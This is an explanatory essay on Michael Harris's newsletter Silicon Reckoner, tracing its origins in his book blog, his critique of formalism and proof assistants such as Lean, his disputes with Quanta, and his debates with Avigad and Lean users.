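# Michael Harris's Silicon Reckoner: origins, aims and recurring themes

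## From Mathematics without Apologies to a newsletter about machines

Silicon Reckoner is a newsletter about how computers, and the industry that builds them, will affect mathematics, for better or worse. Michael Harris, a number theorist at Columbia University, started it on Substack in the summer of 2021. On his Columbia page for *Silicon Reckoner*, he calls it "opinionated" and promises a new text every two weeks. Reletter's directory entry, *Silicon Reckoner*, lists 125 issues by mid-2026, all free. Harris was still writing it after that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia, which he discusses in *Mathematics is not rational, really!*.

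Harris earned his doctorate at Harvard in 1977 under Barry Mazur and held posts at Brandeis and in Paris before joining Columbia, according to the Helix Center, which hosts public discussions in New York. With Richard Taylor, he proved the local Langlands correspondence for general linear groups, which links the arithmetic of certain number systems to the symmetries of matrices.

### Mechanization, formalization and Lean

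Harris uses "mechanization of mathematics" to mean the checking of proofs by machine, the discovery of proofs by machine, and the movement that promotes both. In 2021, checking was much more advanced than discovery. Checking depends on formalization, in which someone rewrites a mathematical argument in a symbolic language so exact that a computer can check every step. The software that does the checking is called a proof assistant, and Lean is the one that comes up most often in the newsletter. Asterisk's *Automating Math* explains the need for such software by noting that a calculator can confirm that 2 + 2 = 4 but cannot check a proof that the square root of two is irrational.

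In his teaching slides, *Can mathematics be done by machine?*, Harris gives the example of Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who campaigns for Lean, entering a proof into a computer one line at a time. The computer rejects his remark that the polynomial X has degree 1. Harris asks his students whether Buzzard or the computer is right.

On paper nobody would argue for that line. Strictly, though, it is false as it stands. The coefficients of a polynomial come from some number system R, and algebra allows a degenerate R whose only element is 0. In that system 1 equals 0, so X, which is 1 times X, is also 0 and does not have degree 1. The correct statement looks roughly like this in Lean:

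```
theorem degree_X {R : Type*} [Semiring R] [Nontrivial R] :
    (X : R[X]).degree = 1
```

The first square bracket gives R addition and multiplication. The second, `Nontrivial R`, rules out the degenerate case. The claim follows the colon. Mathematicians leave out the second condition because every trained reader assumes it without noticing.

Harris objects mostly to formalism, the philosophical view that a proof is just a sequence of formulas derived by fixed rules. He objects less to the activity of formalization, which people can enjoy without accepting formalism.

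Mathematicians have practical reasons to formalize proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales and his student Sam Ferguson finished a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. The proof relied on so much computation that twelve referees spent years on it and would say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Quanta Magazine's *How Close Are Computers to Automating Mathematical Reasoning?* reports that Hales and Ferguson found hundreds of errors when they later checked the proof by computer.

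### The book and its blog

Princeton University Press published Harris's *Mathematics without Apologies: Portrait of a Problematic Vocation* in January 2015, according to his page for the book. The dust jacket, quoted in *Review of Mathematics without Apologies*, describes the book as a tour of the mathematical life that includes philosophy, sociology, film, popular music and several mystical traditions. Computers are not its subject. The reviewer for Harvard Magazine considered the chapters on intuition its core. In them, Harris shows how vague many of the ideas that advance mathematics are.

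Harris has since said that much of the book was a critique of claims that mathematics is "useful". He complained that people make such claims without asking from whose point of view an application counts as useful. The book discusses finance at some length. Banks used mathematics heavily before the crash of 2008, but whether that counts in the subject's favor depends on how the crash affected the person judging. The critique also applies to machines, though less obviously. If mathematics is worth paying for because of what its theorems can do, then a machine that produces the same theorems faster provides everything worth paying for.

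The blog began as a companion to the book. David Corfield (2015), in *Mathematics Without Apologies*, pointed to it in March 2015 from The n-Category Café, a group blog on mathematics and philosophy. At the end of April, Riehl (2015), in *Breakfast at the n-Category Café*, directed readers to a discussion there. Mechanization became a topic on the blog within months of the book's publication. By 13 May Harris was posting about univalent foundations, the program of the Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky to rebuild the foundations of mathematics in a form that suits computer checking. Voevodsky had found an error in one of his own proofs in 1999 and argued for machine verification until his death in 2017. Buzzard later commented on the blog, "I think you're being a luddite!", and Harris took up the remark years afterwards in a newsletter post, *Luddites are misunderstood*.

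In 2016 Harris announced that the blog had "reached the end of its natural life". By his account, it was then a disorganized 120,000-word appendage to an already long book. He later added about 40,000 more words to the blog.

### The quarrel with Quanta

One of those later entries, from about September 2020, concerns Quanta, an online magazine of science and mathematics that Harris had written for. His contributor page, Quanta Magazine's *Michael Harris*, lists one column, from June 2019, in which he argued that people who want to make the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem more reliable misunderstand what makes it important. AI agents at Anthropic have since formalized that proof in 11 days, according to a New Scientist report quoted in the blog *Quick Luddite Notes*. This doesn't answer Harris's objection that certainty was never the main thing the proof offered.

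Harris's grievance with Quanta began when the journalist Stephen Ornes telephoned him for an article on automated reasoning. Harris tells the story in *Replies to my fan mail*, a newsletter post from early 2022. He did not want to be the token skeptic in another piece about the advance of technology, so he made it a condition that Ornes include a sentence to the effect that pure mathematicians prize their work for the understanding it gives, and that "the logic of the market" does not set the worth of that understanding. Ornes agreed. The sentence was in the last draft that Quanta showed Harris, but not in the article published in August 2020. As Harris saw it, the sentence had been replaced by a vacuous line taken out of context from a round table: "Even if computers understand, they don't understand in a human way."

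Neither Quanta nor Ornes appears to have answered publicly, so Harris is the only source for the promise. The published article does support the substance of his complaint. It reports him saying that mathematicians have argued for forty years over whether the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem is a proof, and that by the time he had put a question into a form the software could use, he would have solved it himself. Quanta sums up his position as a "practical objection" about time, without mentioning that his objection was about value.

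On a mailing list for logicians in December 2021, one contributor cited Harris's remark about reframing questions as an example of the "ridiculous" things that "anti-computer people" say. Sanders (2021), in *Interesting article on progress in automated reasoning*, disagreed in part. He pointed to the steep learning curve. As late as 2019, he recalled, he could not get a straight answer when he asked how to define open sets, a basic notion of analysis, in formalized mathematics. Chow (2021), in *Interesting article on progress in automated reasoning*, said that he often disagreed with Harris but would not reject the four-color remark without knowing more.

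Harris himself called his lost sentence "abusive and rather underhanded" in the 2020 blog entry, because it defines the pure mathematician as someone who lives up to an impossible ideal. He still used it in the slides for the ninth week of a course he taught at Columbia that autumn with the literary theorist Gayatri Spivak.

The slides for *Can mathematics be done by machine?* give six mock reasons not to trust human beings with mathematics: they are sentimental, mortal, error-prone, political, easily bored and imprecise. The slides also describe how Gaspard de Prony organized the calculation of French logarithm tables as a pyramid, with a few distinguished mathematicians at the top and seventy or eighty workers at the bottom who only added and subtracted. Charles Babbage proposed to replace the bottom layer with machinery. Harris asked which level today's distinguished mathematicians expect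 to occupy once research is mechanized.

A second dispute with Quanta followed. In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist at Bonn, used the blog of Buzzard's Xena project, which teaches mathematicians to use Lean, to challenge its users to formalize a difficult theorem of his own. *Mathematics and the Formal Turn* (2023) counts the result, the Liquid Tensor Experiment, as a landmark; Scholze acknowledged the achievement on 5 June 2021. Harris had guessed how the press would report a success, and he offered Quanta a column with a different reading, built around the sentence the magazine had cut. Quanta turned it down. Harris calls the grounds "spurious and easily falsifiable" but does not set them out in his later account. He suspects that the column did not fit a story Quanta had already chosen, in which novelty comes first and criticism of large technology companies stays mild, though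 editors reject columns for many reasons. He was still criticizing the magazine in May 2025, when he headed a *Silicon Reckoner* post "Quanta disappoints yet again" (Harris, 2025).

### "Unaccompanied" mathematics

Harris set out the fuller argument on 28 January 2021 in a talk, *Should human beings be permitted to practice mathematics unaccompanied?* (2021). In his slides, he contrasted unaccompanied mathematics with mathematics that has "a mechanical seal of approval". He had in mind colleagues who cheerfully predicted that journals would one day require such a seal. One of them, the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers, had told Quanta he could imagine authors having to get their papers past an automatic checker.

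Harris expected formalization to go from a convenience to a requirement without anyone putting it to a vote, as the typesetting system LaTeX had. Mathematics departments once employed technical typists. Then publishers came to expect manuscripts in LaTeX, the typists disappeared, and mathematicians did the work themselves. He worried that in the end nobody but the author and the machine would need to understand a proof.

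He then turned to Jeremy Avigad's version of the formalist account of proof. Avigad, a philosopher and logician, holds that judging a proof correct amounts to judging that a formal derivation exists. Harris granted that this account is useful because it turns proofs into objects that mathematicians can study like any others. But he objected that it leaves out most of what mathematicians judge. They ask whether a proof is beautiful, helps them understand, and opens up new work. They also want it to be valid, but he said validity is "almost always a routine matter" and the only item on this list that a proof checker is likely to help with.

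The "almost always" is the weak point. Harris had told his students a few months earlier that most actual proofs contain mistakes, and Hales and Voevodsky both turned to computer checking after trouble with real proofs. Harris could reply that mathematicians usually repair such mistakes without losing the idea of the proof, and often they do. But then his disagreement with Buzzard is partly about how often the repairs fail, which is a question of fact rather than values.

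The rest of the talk dealt with the prediction that computers will "beat" or "replace" human mathematicians. Harris thought this made sense only if mathematics exists to produce proofs, since it is unclear what it would mean to beat people at explaining something to each other. He thought mathematics was valuable as "a way of being human", and he rejected the defense that society should keep mathematicians in reserve for emergencies such as pandemics. Emergencies do not call for much number theory, he said, and mathematicians do not see themselves as emergency workers. He ended by claiming that no meaningful barrier separates the prediction that machines will replace mathematicians from the prediction that they will replace people altogether, though the slides contain little argument for this.

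At the time, even the people Harris was criticizing thought computers were a long way from replacing mathematicians. That December, Buzzard (2021) assured mathematicians that computers would not put them out of a job, and promised to eat his hat if one proved the Riemann hypothesis "all by itself" within ten years. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the help of AI. In *The human voice*, Sloan (2026) admired how human Alpöge's note about the proof was.

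### The move to Substack

Harris discovered Substack in October 2020, as a subscriber to someone else's newsletter. He began his own in July or the first days of August 2021. He wrote in his first post, "zeroth day", that he had been considering the idea for more than nine months since that October, so the post dates from July at the earliest. A later post appeared on 4 August, and Lean users were arguing about it the next day. The two-week schedule makes July the more likely month for the first post.

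He gave several reasons for moving to Substack. On the blog he kept being tempted to reargue the controversies over his book, and he preferred to declare them stalemated and think about something else. Substack claimed more than 12 million visits a month, but he found only one mathematics newsletter there and wanted to know whether there was room for more. Two friends had also urged him to write a second book, one that would sell, but after he drafted two proposals they advised him to keep his day job. The newsletter would use the material from the proposals and serve, "inconspicuously", as a market survey. It was free, but he said that this might change.

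His later accounts emphasize different causes. In *Replies to my fan mail* he says that he started sooner than planned because he was impatient to find an outlet for one draft of the essay that had grown out of the rejected column. In *Luddites are misunderstood* he traces the newsletter to a round table on "Embodied AI" about five years earlier, at the New York Psychoanalytic Institute. There he asked why a handful of corporations should make such consequential decisions without democratic oversight. A historian replied with the story of Gandhi's campaign for handloom weaving, which the historian called noble and futile. Harris wondered for years why the defeat of one resistance should show that the next would fail. These accounts are compatible, since the question could come from the round table and Quanta's rejection of the column could still lead him to publish sooner.

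Harris carried the book's critique of "usefulness" into the newsletter and applied it to "progress". In 2020 Buzzard had told Quanta that digitizing mathematics was "going to make it better", and Harris asked by what standard, as he had with "useful". The stakes were also higher than in the book, where he had objected to a poor description of his profession. He now warned that unless mathematicians could say why human mathematics is good by some measure other than utility, the people who make such decisions would declare it obsolete.

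The Mathematics without Apologies blog survived in a reduced role. Harris had already decided twice to end it, but he closed comments on Substack and directed readers with objections to a 2020 entry on the blog.

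## What the newsletter set out to do and how it is written

In "zeroth day", the first post on Silicon Reckoner, Harris set out to explore why mathematicians had held no sustained discussion of mechanization while the public was arguing loudly about the perils and promises of AI. Mathematicians had written about proof-checking machines, but nearly always to explain how they would help.

Harris doubted an innocent explanation for the growing interest in these machines, that it came from inside mathematics. Mathematicians have long wanted proofs that nobody can dispute, and the attempt to perfect that ideal in symbolic logic led to the digital computer. His reason for doubt was that AI had saturated the culture, but the evidence he cited, a recent Godzilla film about a runaway AI, is weak. Hales and Voevodsky turned to computer checking because of trouble with actual proofs, not because of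 popular culture.

### Would mechanization make mathematics "better"?

Harris proposed to treat mechanization as part of the history of mathematics. He drew on the historian Michel-Rolph Trouillot, who pointed out that "history" can mean what happened or what people know and tell about it, and that the boundary between the two often shifts. On this view, the history of mathematics includes both a campaign for proof assistants and the campaigners' story about why it counts as progress.

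Harris's main argument starts from the observation that almost all mathematicians who write about mechanization present it as a means for mathematics to achieve its goals better. He objects that a historical process also changes goals. If mechanization transforms mathematics as radically as its promoters claim, the word "mathematics" will mean something different afterward. Harris concludes that it is "literally nonsensical" to ask whether mechanization will make mathematics better. He allows that people can still ask whether mechanization is a good thing, as long as they don't try to answer solely by reference to mathematics as they now understand it.

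The argument supports only that last claim, which is much weaker than "nonsensical". Mathematicians have changed their standards before. In a 2025 comment thread on Silicon Reckoner, a reader brought up the infinite sums that Leonhard Euler evaluated in the eighteenth century, using arguments that Karl Weierstrass and others made rigorous only in the nineteenth. Weierstrass changed what counted as a proof, but mathematicians still readily say that he improved the subject, because enough of the old goals survived to allow a comparison. The new rigor led to fewer errors and more ideas, and Euler presumably wanted both.

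Judging whether mathematics has improved is harder when its goals diverge. Suppose that in fifty years computers produce vast numbers of correct theorems that no person understands. Someone who values correctness will say that mathematics has improved, someone who values understanding will say that it has declined, and no theorem will settle the disagreement. This is a real difficulty, but people face it whenever they make a choice that will change what they want. Harris also can't conclude that "better" makes no sense across such a change, because then "worse" would make no sense either, and he wants to say that mechanization might destroy something valuable.

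The Fields medalist Akshay Venkatesh starts from nearly the same premise as Harris, that mechanical reasoning will change what mathematics is. He concludes that mathematicians must renegotiate the subject among themselves and with society. This seems more useful than Harris's conclusion, because people can only negotiate over futures they can compare.

Harris turned to Paul Ernest for a standard from outside mathematics. Ernest distinguishes two ways pure mathematics can be good. It is epistemically good if it is clear, well justified and in keeping with the standards of the mathematical community, and ethically good if it benefits humankind. Harris granted that mechanization promises to improve mathematics by one version of the epistemic standard. But he thought both its supporters and its opponents had neglected the ethical one, and he asked how replacing mathematicians with machines could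 contribute to human flourishing. A supporter might answer that the theorems could have uses. Harris would then ask who benefits from them, as he did in his book.

### "Existential" stakes and machine intelligence

Silicon Reckoner is about whether mathematics can go on being a human vocation. Harris calls the stakes of mechanization "existential", meaning that it affects the nature of mathematics, or its self-understanding. In writing about AI, the word usually refers to human extinction. In his review of Marcus du Sautoy's *The Creativity Code*, published in the newsletter, Harris distinguishes these stakes from the private crisis of someone who wonders what a life's work is worth if it can someday be reproduced without effort. He says he has that crisis all the time and doesn't need machines to bring it on.

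He took the private crisis seriously, though. By the time he finished his doctorate, at least four of his fellow mathematics students had died by suicide. In "zeroth day" he asked the people who forecast the end of human mathematics to be less relaxed about driving someone to despair. Above all, he wanted readers of the newsletter to learn that mathematicians are "sensitive creatures".

Harris deliberately says little about whether AI systems are intelligent, whether they could be, or what that would take. "None of these is my problem", he wrote, except as a citizen. He does say that the industry has already changed how people live and the ideas they use to think about their lives, whether or not its products are intelligent. He had become less reserved by August 2026, when he headed a section of *Mathematics is not rational, really!* with a philosopher's statement that it is untrue to say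 that computers "think".

His interest in AI risk is indirect as well. *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”* quotes a passage in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell says he wrote *Human Compatible* to warn that superintelligence could end human history and to show how people can prevent it. Harris wrote in early 2022 that a review of the book was "obligatory" for the newsletter, even though Russell says very little about mathematics. Harris valued the book for what it showed about people in a position to do something about technological change, and about whether they see that change as inevitable and desirable.

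The du Sautoy review, the first in the series, shows how Harris reads such books. He begins by telling readers that the book is worth reading and that they can stop there if that is all they want to know. Du Sautoy, an Oxford mathematician, asks whether an algorithm can pass what he calls the Lovelace Test, by repeatedly producing something new, surprising and valuable in a way its programmer cannot explain. Harris follows the book through Go, painting and jazz to machine-generated theorems, and writes "Exactly!" when du Sautoy says that these left him cold and made him wonder what the point of mathematics is.

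Harris picks up on the word "job" in du Sautoy's worry that "the job of being a mathematician" may not stay human. He replies that when machines eliminate jobs, that is a political crisis, and decisions about it need democratic oversight. But he sees mathematics as one of the ways people give their lives meaning, and he thinks others can take this away only by force. For the foreseeable future, he expects human beings, "not Terminators", to exert that force.

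Harris bases a lot on the word "job", even though he admits that du Sautoy doesn't really think of mathematics as one. Most mathematicians also need a salary to spend their days on this source of meaning. The review is now dated, too. Harris wrote in it that engineers had very little to show for their efforts at mathematical creativity. By the summer of 2026, as he himself reports, Gowers and Hales were both citing the counterexample to Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture as a result whose legitimate author is an AI.

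### Ground rules and motives

In "zeroth day", Harris also promised not to predict that mathematicians would never submit en masse to proof checkers, or that mathematics would decline from a profession to a pastime. He came close to breaking the first promise within a year, when he wrote in *Replies to my fan mail* that formalization was of marginal interest to mathematicians and "likely to remain so", though he added that money from the tech industry could change this.

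Harris promised never to declare that something "is not mathematics", but to ask what such a statement means and who is entitled to make it. He also promised to deny any technical understanding of proof assistants or AI, even where he had a pretty good idea of how they work, because his grasp of the technicalities "should never be an issue". This rule makes it harder for critics to dismiss him over a mistake about Lean, but some of the questions he cares about are technical. In August 2026 he wanted to know how much of language models' mathematical ability comes from deliberate training by mathematicians. Tony Feng, who has trained models himself, had told him privately that people overestimate this, while Anthropic's Claude gave an answer that seemed to contradict Feng. Harris couldn't settle the question, and joked that it needed a Philosopher-King with the power of subpoena.

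Harris also made two pledges about the writing. He would not try to produce polished texts, since otherwise he would never get started, and he would present positions he disagreed with in their strongest form. He has not always kept the second pledge. In a newsletter essay on formalism from early 2022, he called a statement by Avigad "militant", and later added a footnote withdrawing the word and apologizing.

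Lean users had been speculating about Harris's intentions for months on their public chat forum when he answered in *Replies to my fan mail* that the newsletter was "not about you!" He gave three motives for writing it. The main one was to force himself to keep writing, so that he could still produce a few decent sentences when he needed to.

The second aim was to correct a caricature of mathematics common among humanities scholars, which Harris had been fighting since the "Science Wars" of the 1990s, a public quarrel over the authority of science. He finds the caricature in Edgar Allan Poe's *The Purloined Letter*, where a character says he never met a mathematician who did not secretly believe that x² + px was "absolutely and unconditionally equal to q". Harris thinks that some promoters of mechanization reinforce this picture, and he doesn't want his humanities colleagues to mistake it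 for actual mathematics.

His third motive was to place mechanization in its social history. He wanted to know how the movement builds a vocabulary, an ideology and a community, and where it gets its resources. He called the Lean users' chat archive a "goldmine" for studying these questions. He told the Lean users that his own reaction to formalization was boredom, not fear or anger.

These motives don't fit well with "zeroth day", which started from the silence of mathematicians. Harris now said the newsletter was not especially directed at mathematicians, but three years later his guest contributors still described it as "primarily directed to mathematicians".

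### Kinds of post

Many of the posts are essays. *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, from August 2026, begins with a panel at the Philadelphia congress, discusses Michel Foucault's views on authorship, then particle detectors and the Bhopal disaster, and ends with a nineteenth-century dispute over whether logic derives from experience. Others are book reviews, such as the one of *Empire of AI* that *Silicon Reckoner* lists for 10 July 2025.

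Harris also posts slides from his lectures. On 12 March 2025 he posted "Mechanization of mathematics: who decides?", from the Joint Mathematics Meeting in Seattle that January. His title plays on the meeting's official theme, "We Decide Our Future: Mathematics in the Age of AI". Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025) takes its title from a slide in another talk there, which predicted that the techniques that succeeded at chess would also succeed at proofs.

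Harris uses some posts to pass on messages for other people. On 21 March 2025 he published one, unrelated to machines, from the imprisoned mathematician Azat Miftakhov, at the request of Miftakhov's wife. On 2 July he published a French union's statement on working with AI, whose title ends "Je préfèrerais ne pas!" ("I would prefer not to!").

Guest posts let other writers develop a sustained argument. In June 2025 the philosophers Walter Dean and Alberto Naibo contributed *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, which summarizes a paper on whether AI could make open problems easy. In his introduction, Harris quoted the title of a conference talk, which asked whether scaling laws would "solve" theorem proving, alongside a threat to send in the federal government to "solve" rioting in Los Angeles. Dean and Naibo took a more sober tone, recalling that Alonzo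 Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every statement, whether it follows from a given set of axioms. Even in simple theories where such an algorithm exists, some short statements have no proof of feasible length. Dean and Naibo concluded that settling significant open questions would stay hard for machines as well as people.

They supported this by reviewing what machines had achieved so far. Most of these successes involved statements of the form "there is a number n with a certain property", where a computer can check 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds an example. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, covers infinitely many numbers, so no search of this kind can confirm it.

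A class of problems can be impossibly hard as a whole even when the particular ones that mathematicians care about are not. Dean and Naibo recognized this and allowed that a newspaper might announce an automated solution to a famous problem tomorrow, but they thought mathematicians could take some solace until then. The Riemann hypothesis is on the list of Millennium Problems they used to illustrate significance, and can be put in the same "for every n" form as Goldbach's conjecture. Alpöge's AI-assisted proof came seventeen months after their post.

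### Satire and digression

In late June 2026, just before the Philadelphia congress, Harris published a satire in Silicon Reckoner called *Two modest proposals*. It borrows its method from Jonathan Swift, who in 1729 recommended in the calm voice of an economist that the Irish poor sell their babies as food. Harris adopts the outlook of a Silicon Valley oligarch and looks at two cartoon maps of the world as seen from California, both of which leave out Philadelphia, where he grew up. He reasons that if technology is destiny, the empty space between New York and Washington must be meant for data centers. He adds that the Liberty Bell can be moved and the museum collections can go to California, which lacks old world culture.

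The joke becomes uncomfortable when Harris turns to the residents. Philadelphia covers 142.7 square miles and had 2.07 million people at its peak; the Gaza Strip covers 141 square miles and has about 2.1 million. He writes that anyone who thinks the world would not stand for uprooting a settled population doesn't know much about the world. The similar figures make it harder to dismiss the proposal as impossible, although they prove nothing about data centers. Readers who came for mathematics may well feel ambushed.

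His second proposal is aimed at mathematicians, who had been telling the media how AI would transform their subject in 2, 5 or 15 years, "saying everything and its opposite". Harris suggests replacing them all with one official voice, an AI avatar of Alexander Grothendieck, who reshaped algebraic geometry in the 1960s. To show it can be done, he has the Chinese model DeepSeek write a short essay in Grothendieck's manner. In ChatGPT's assessment, the style strongly resembles Grothendieck's but the text does not read like an authentic quotation. Harris still votes to add it to the collected works.

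In the essay, DeepSeek's Grothendieck complains that AI is a machine for closing doors and that mathematics will be poorer once it has lost its questioning. This is close to what Harris has been arguing for years, which complicates the joke, because a machine had produced a passable version of his side of the argument on request. He says only that the text left him "somewhat uneasy".

Even outside the satires, Harris digresses constantly. He told the Lean users that he enjoys writing convoluted sentences and breaking off mid-paragraph for something whose relevance may not be clear at first. In the newsletter's December 2024 post *Terence Tao on Machine-Assisted Proofs*, he grants that Tao, a Fields medalist at UCLA, makes a pretty good case for machine assistance. But he stops at Tao's remark that large collaborations might need "project managers" and wonders why Tao didn't say orchestra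 conductor or choreographer. He recalls that his own title in Paris was *chef d'équipe*, or "team boss". Harris uses the digression to make his point that mathematicians are importing the habits of industry along with its tools, and it is more effective than a general complaint would be.

The digressions in the same post make Harris's most practical suggestion easy to miss. He suggests that proposals to mechanize mathematics should carry energy ratings like household appliances, but only near the end, after Mozart and a Laurie Anderson album. He seems to know this, since he addresses readers who "have been skimming the text up to now".

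Harris's style also leads to misreadings. Some Lean users took his post of 4 August 2021 as an attack on people who enjoy formalizing. Harris replied that in its final paragraph he objects only to hiring actual machines as colleagues if the machines don't enjoy the work, and he accused one critic of "Selective Reading Syndrome". But a writer who leaves the key qualification to the last paragraph should expect to be misread. Readers also can't always tell which of his sentences he would defend. In the same reply he called symbolic logic the place "where theorems go to die", then admitted in a footnote that this wasn't quite what he thought and that the sentence had been too much fun to leave out.

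### Frequency and comments

Harris planned to write about 3,000 words every two weeks. By its own count, *Silicon Reckoner* had reached 125 issues by mid-June 2026, an average of almost exactly one every two weeks over nearly five years. But the spacing is uneven. In 2025 he posted on 14 May and again the next day, then not until 8 June, and the four posts before mid-June 2026 came roughly a month apart. Not every issue is an essay. The one of 15 May 2025 was a late request for suggestions before a meeting a few hours away.

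Harris at first directed readers to comment on his old blog, warning that he would not publish every comment, and he was still sending them there in early 2022. By 2025 readers could comment on the newsletter itself, and some threads were long.

In a reply to a reader on Silicon Reckoner, evidently written by Harris, he conceded that the newsletter had used the word "mechanization" for four years without defining it. He then defined a machine as "a device for eliminating ambiguity", or, in other words, for eliminating freedom. By this definition, the proof assistant Lean is a machine, and so is the *Éléments de mathématique*, the austere treatise that a group of mostly French mathematicians began publishing under the name Bourbaki decades before proof assistants existed. Harris added that no machine can eliminate freedom entirely, since someone could always reprogram Lean to accept any proof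 that contains the word "elephant". Another reader objected that a washing machine had increased his freedom, at least as long as he had nobody else to do his laundry.

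## Proof, formalization and authorship as human practices

Harris made his fullest case against formalism in early 2022, in a newsletter essay called "The Central Dogma of Mathematical Formalism". He took the title from a lecture by Giuseppe Longo, who had compared formalism to the Central Dogma of molecular biology. Francis Crick gave that name in 1958 to his claim that information about sequence can pass into a protein but never out of it. Geneticists later learned fairly little from the full sequence of the human genome about how an organism develops. Harris thought a symbolic code for proofs would be an equally inadequate account of mathematics.

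### Formalism as a value and as a point of view

In Silicon Reckoner, Harris spells out the formalist definition of a proof as a sequence of formulas in which each is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and the last is a theorem. Mathematicians almost never write proofs like this, so a formalist has to connect their actual proofs to formal ones. Harris found this connection, the Central Dogma, in a 2020 paper by Avigad, who wrote that an informal statement counts as a theorem "if and only if its formal counterpart has a formal derivation".

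Harris distinguishes a value, which one person can hold and another can ignore, from a point of view, which its holder has to defend as true for everyone. He considers formalism as legitimate a value as an ethics based on religion, and objects only when someone claims it is universally valid. He had heard such a claim in 2011, when Voevodsky predicted that within five years no serious journal would accept an article without formal verification. That didn't happen, but Charles Hoskinson had since backed the idea with a gift to Carnegie Mellon, where Avigad teaches.

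Harris himself sees proof as a social process. Gowers had questioned the "only if" on Twitter in August 2021, while granting that anyone who has formalized a proof in Lean has "definitely got a proof". Harris disliked even this, because it treats a proof as an object someone can have. He had earlier described Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as the start of "an open-ended dialogue" among mathematicians.

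Harris calls such views inclinations, which relieves him of having to defend them. But he also told the Lean users that he wanted colleagues in the humanities to see his picture as more representative of mathematical practice, which is a claim about how mathematicians work and can be wrong.

### Theorem 2.5.6

In his main example, Harris panicked one morning when he was skimming a new preprint and read that something in it "contradicts Harris's Theorem 2.5.6", a result he had published more than thirty years earlier. He looked up the theorem and found a jumble of symbols whose meaning he had forgotten. Reconstructing his proof would take weeks. Finding a mistake in the preprint looked no easier, since the line came at the end of nearly 100 pages that relied on more than 100 other publications.

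One claim sounded wrong to him, though. The preprint dealt with unitary representations, in which a group of symmetries acts on a space without changing lengths. Parameters classify the representations of the group in question, and a basic principle known to specialists is that one of these parameters must be bounded. The preprint seemed to let it be unbounded. Harris started writing to one of the authors to point this out, but as he set out their steps he realized that they agreed with him. They were using a proof by contradiction to show that a representation could not have a certain undesirable property. They assumed that it did and deduced that the parameter could be unbounded, which contradicted Harris's theorem. The theorem was a precise version of the basic principle, which they could just as well have cited instead.

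Harris did not think about formal derivations at any point, and after thirty years he still had the heuristic but no longer had the proof. The story supports another view he leans towards, that the goal of mathematics is to turn rigorous proofs into heuristics, which people then use to find new proofs.

The story is a weak argument against the Central Dogma. Avigad says that whatever psychological processes readers use are reliable insofar as they track whether a derivation exists. He does not claim that readers think about derivations. Harris could trust his heuristic because a theorem justified it. A formal version might have spared him the panic, since a proof assistant displays the assumptions in force at each line.

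Harris also found it hard to imagine an AI using common sense, as he had, to reach the right reading. He compared the task to a standard test of language comprehension, working out what "it" refers to when a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" was too big. Language models now answer such questions easily, and a model that can settle open conjectures can presumably tell an assumption from a conclusion.

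### Avigad's argument

Harris introduced Avigad's sentence as a "militant but unsubstantiated" attempt to speak for mathematics, but he quoted only the conclusion of an argument. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) also quotes the steps before it. Avigad first observes that mathematicians who know enough logic can generally agree on a formal statement that expresses an informal claim. With enough work, people can turn a correct proof of the claim into a formal derivation. Conversely, a formal derivation is enough to justify the claim. The "if and only if" follows from these two steps.

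The argument depends mostly on the step from a correct proof to a derivation. This step could be read as a definition of "correct", which would make it true by definition but uninformative about mathematical practice. It could also be read as a prediction that people who try hard enough to formalize a correct proof will succeed. That prediction has a good record. Formalizers have worked on the Kepler conjecture, Scholze's challenge and Fermat's Last Theorem, and each proof survived, sometimes after repairs.

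In the footnote that withdrew "militant", Harris stands by "unsubstantiated" if Avigad meant his claim to describe mathematics as it is, but not if he meant it as a philosopher's rational reconstruction. The distinction is fair, though the formalizers' successes make the claim look more plausible as a description than it did in 2022.

Avigad was also more interested in practice than the quotation suggests. In *Reliability of mathematical inference*, Avigad (2019) explains that formal derivations are complex and fragile and that informal proofs look very different from them, which makes it puzzling that mathematicians manage to meet a formal standard at all. Much of his paper describes the habits that let them do so.

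Other critics have found more precise problems with the formalist account. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (2026) distinguishes two readings of it. On the thin reading, a correct proof requires only that some derivation of the theorem exists. On the thick reading, a derivation must correspond to that particular proof. Euclid and Leonhard Euler proved in quite different ways that there are infinitely many primes, and on the thin reading a single derivation would be enough to make both proofs correct. It would also be enough to make a flawed argument for the same conclusion correct. Avigad writes of turning a proof into a derivation, which suggests the thick reading, but then he needs to explain what makes a derivation correspond to a proof. Harris could have used this objection, because mathematicians would have to judge the correspondence informally.

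*Accepted proofs* (2023) objects that, on Avigad's view, the theorem Scholze proved with Dustin Clausen became a theorem only when Lean confirmed it. This objection is less successful, because Avigad requires that a derivation exist, not that anyone has written it down.

Harris promised an extended review of Avigad's paper together with a newer one, *Varieties of mathematical understanding* (Avigad, 2022), which considers how computers challenge current ideas of what it means to understand mathematics. The two men agree about a lot. Avigad (2026) writes in *Mathematical Understanding* that people ultimately look to mathematics for understanding and not just for true statements, which Harris has been saying for years.

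Harris and Avigad's remaining disagreement is about what makes a proof correct, and Avigad has the stronger position. Harris's social process explains how mathematicians come to accept a proof, but they sometimes accept bad ones, as they did with the proof in which Voevodsky found his own error. To say that they were wrong, Harris needs a standard other than their acceptance, and he doesn't offer one.

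### Objections from the Lean forum

Harris answered the Lean users on the Zulip forum in *Replies to my fan mail*, which is also the source for their objections here.

Filippo Nuccio complained that Harris had no right to speak for all mathematicians in his sentence about "the logic of the market". Harris agreed and noted that he had condemned the sentence himself eleven months earlier. But he still speaks for mathematicians in the same post, when he tells a computer scientist what "actually matters to human mathematicians".

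The computer scientist, who posted as Mac, worried that Harris was confusing logic with rhetoric. Mac hoped that mathematics follows objectively from its principles and is not just a matter of consensus. Harris replied that philosophers have always tried and failed to separate logical from rhetorical argument. He added that mathematicians care about other things, such as definitions. Scholze had described taking years to find the right definition, and Harris calls writing one a creative act, neither logical nor rhetorical.

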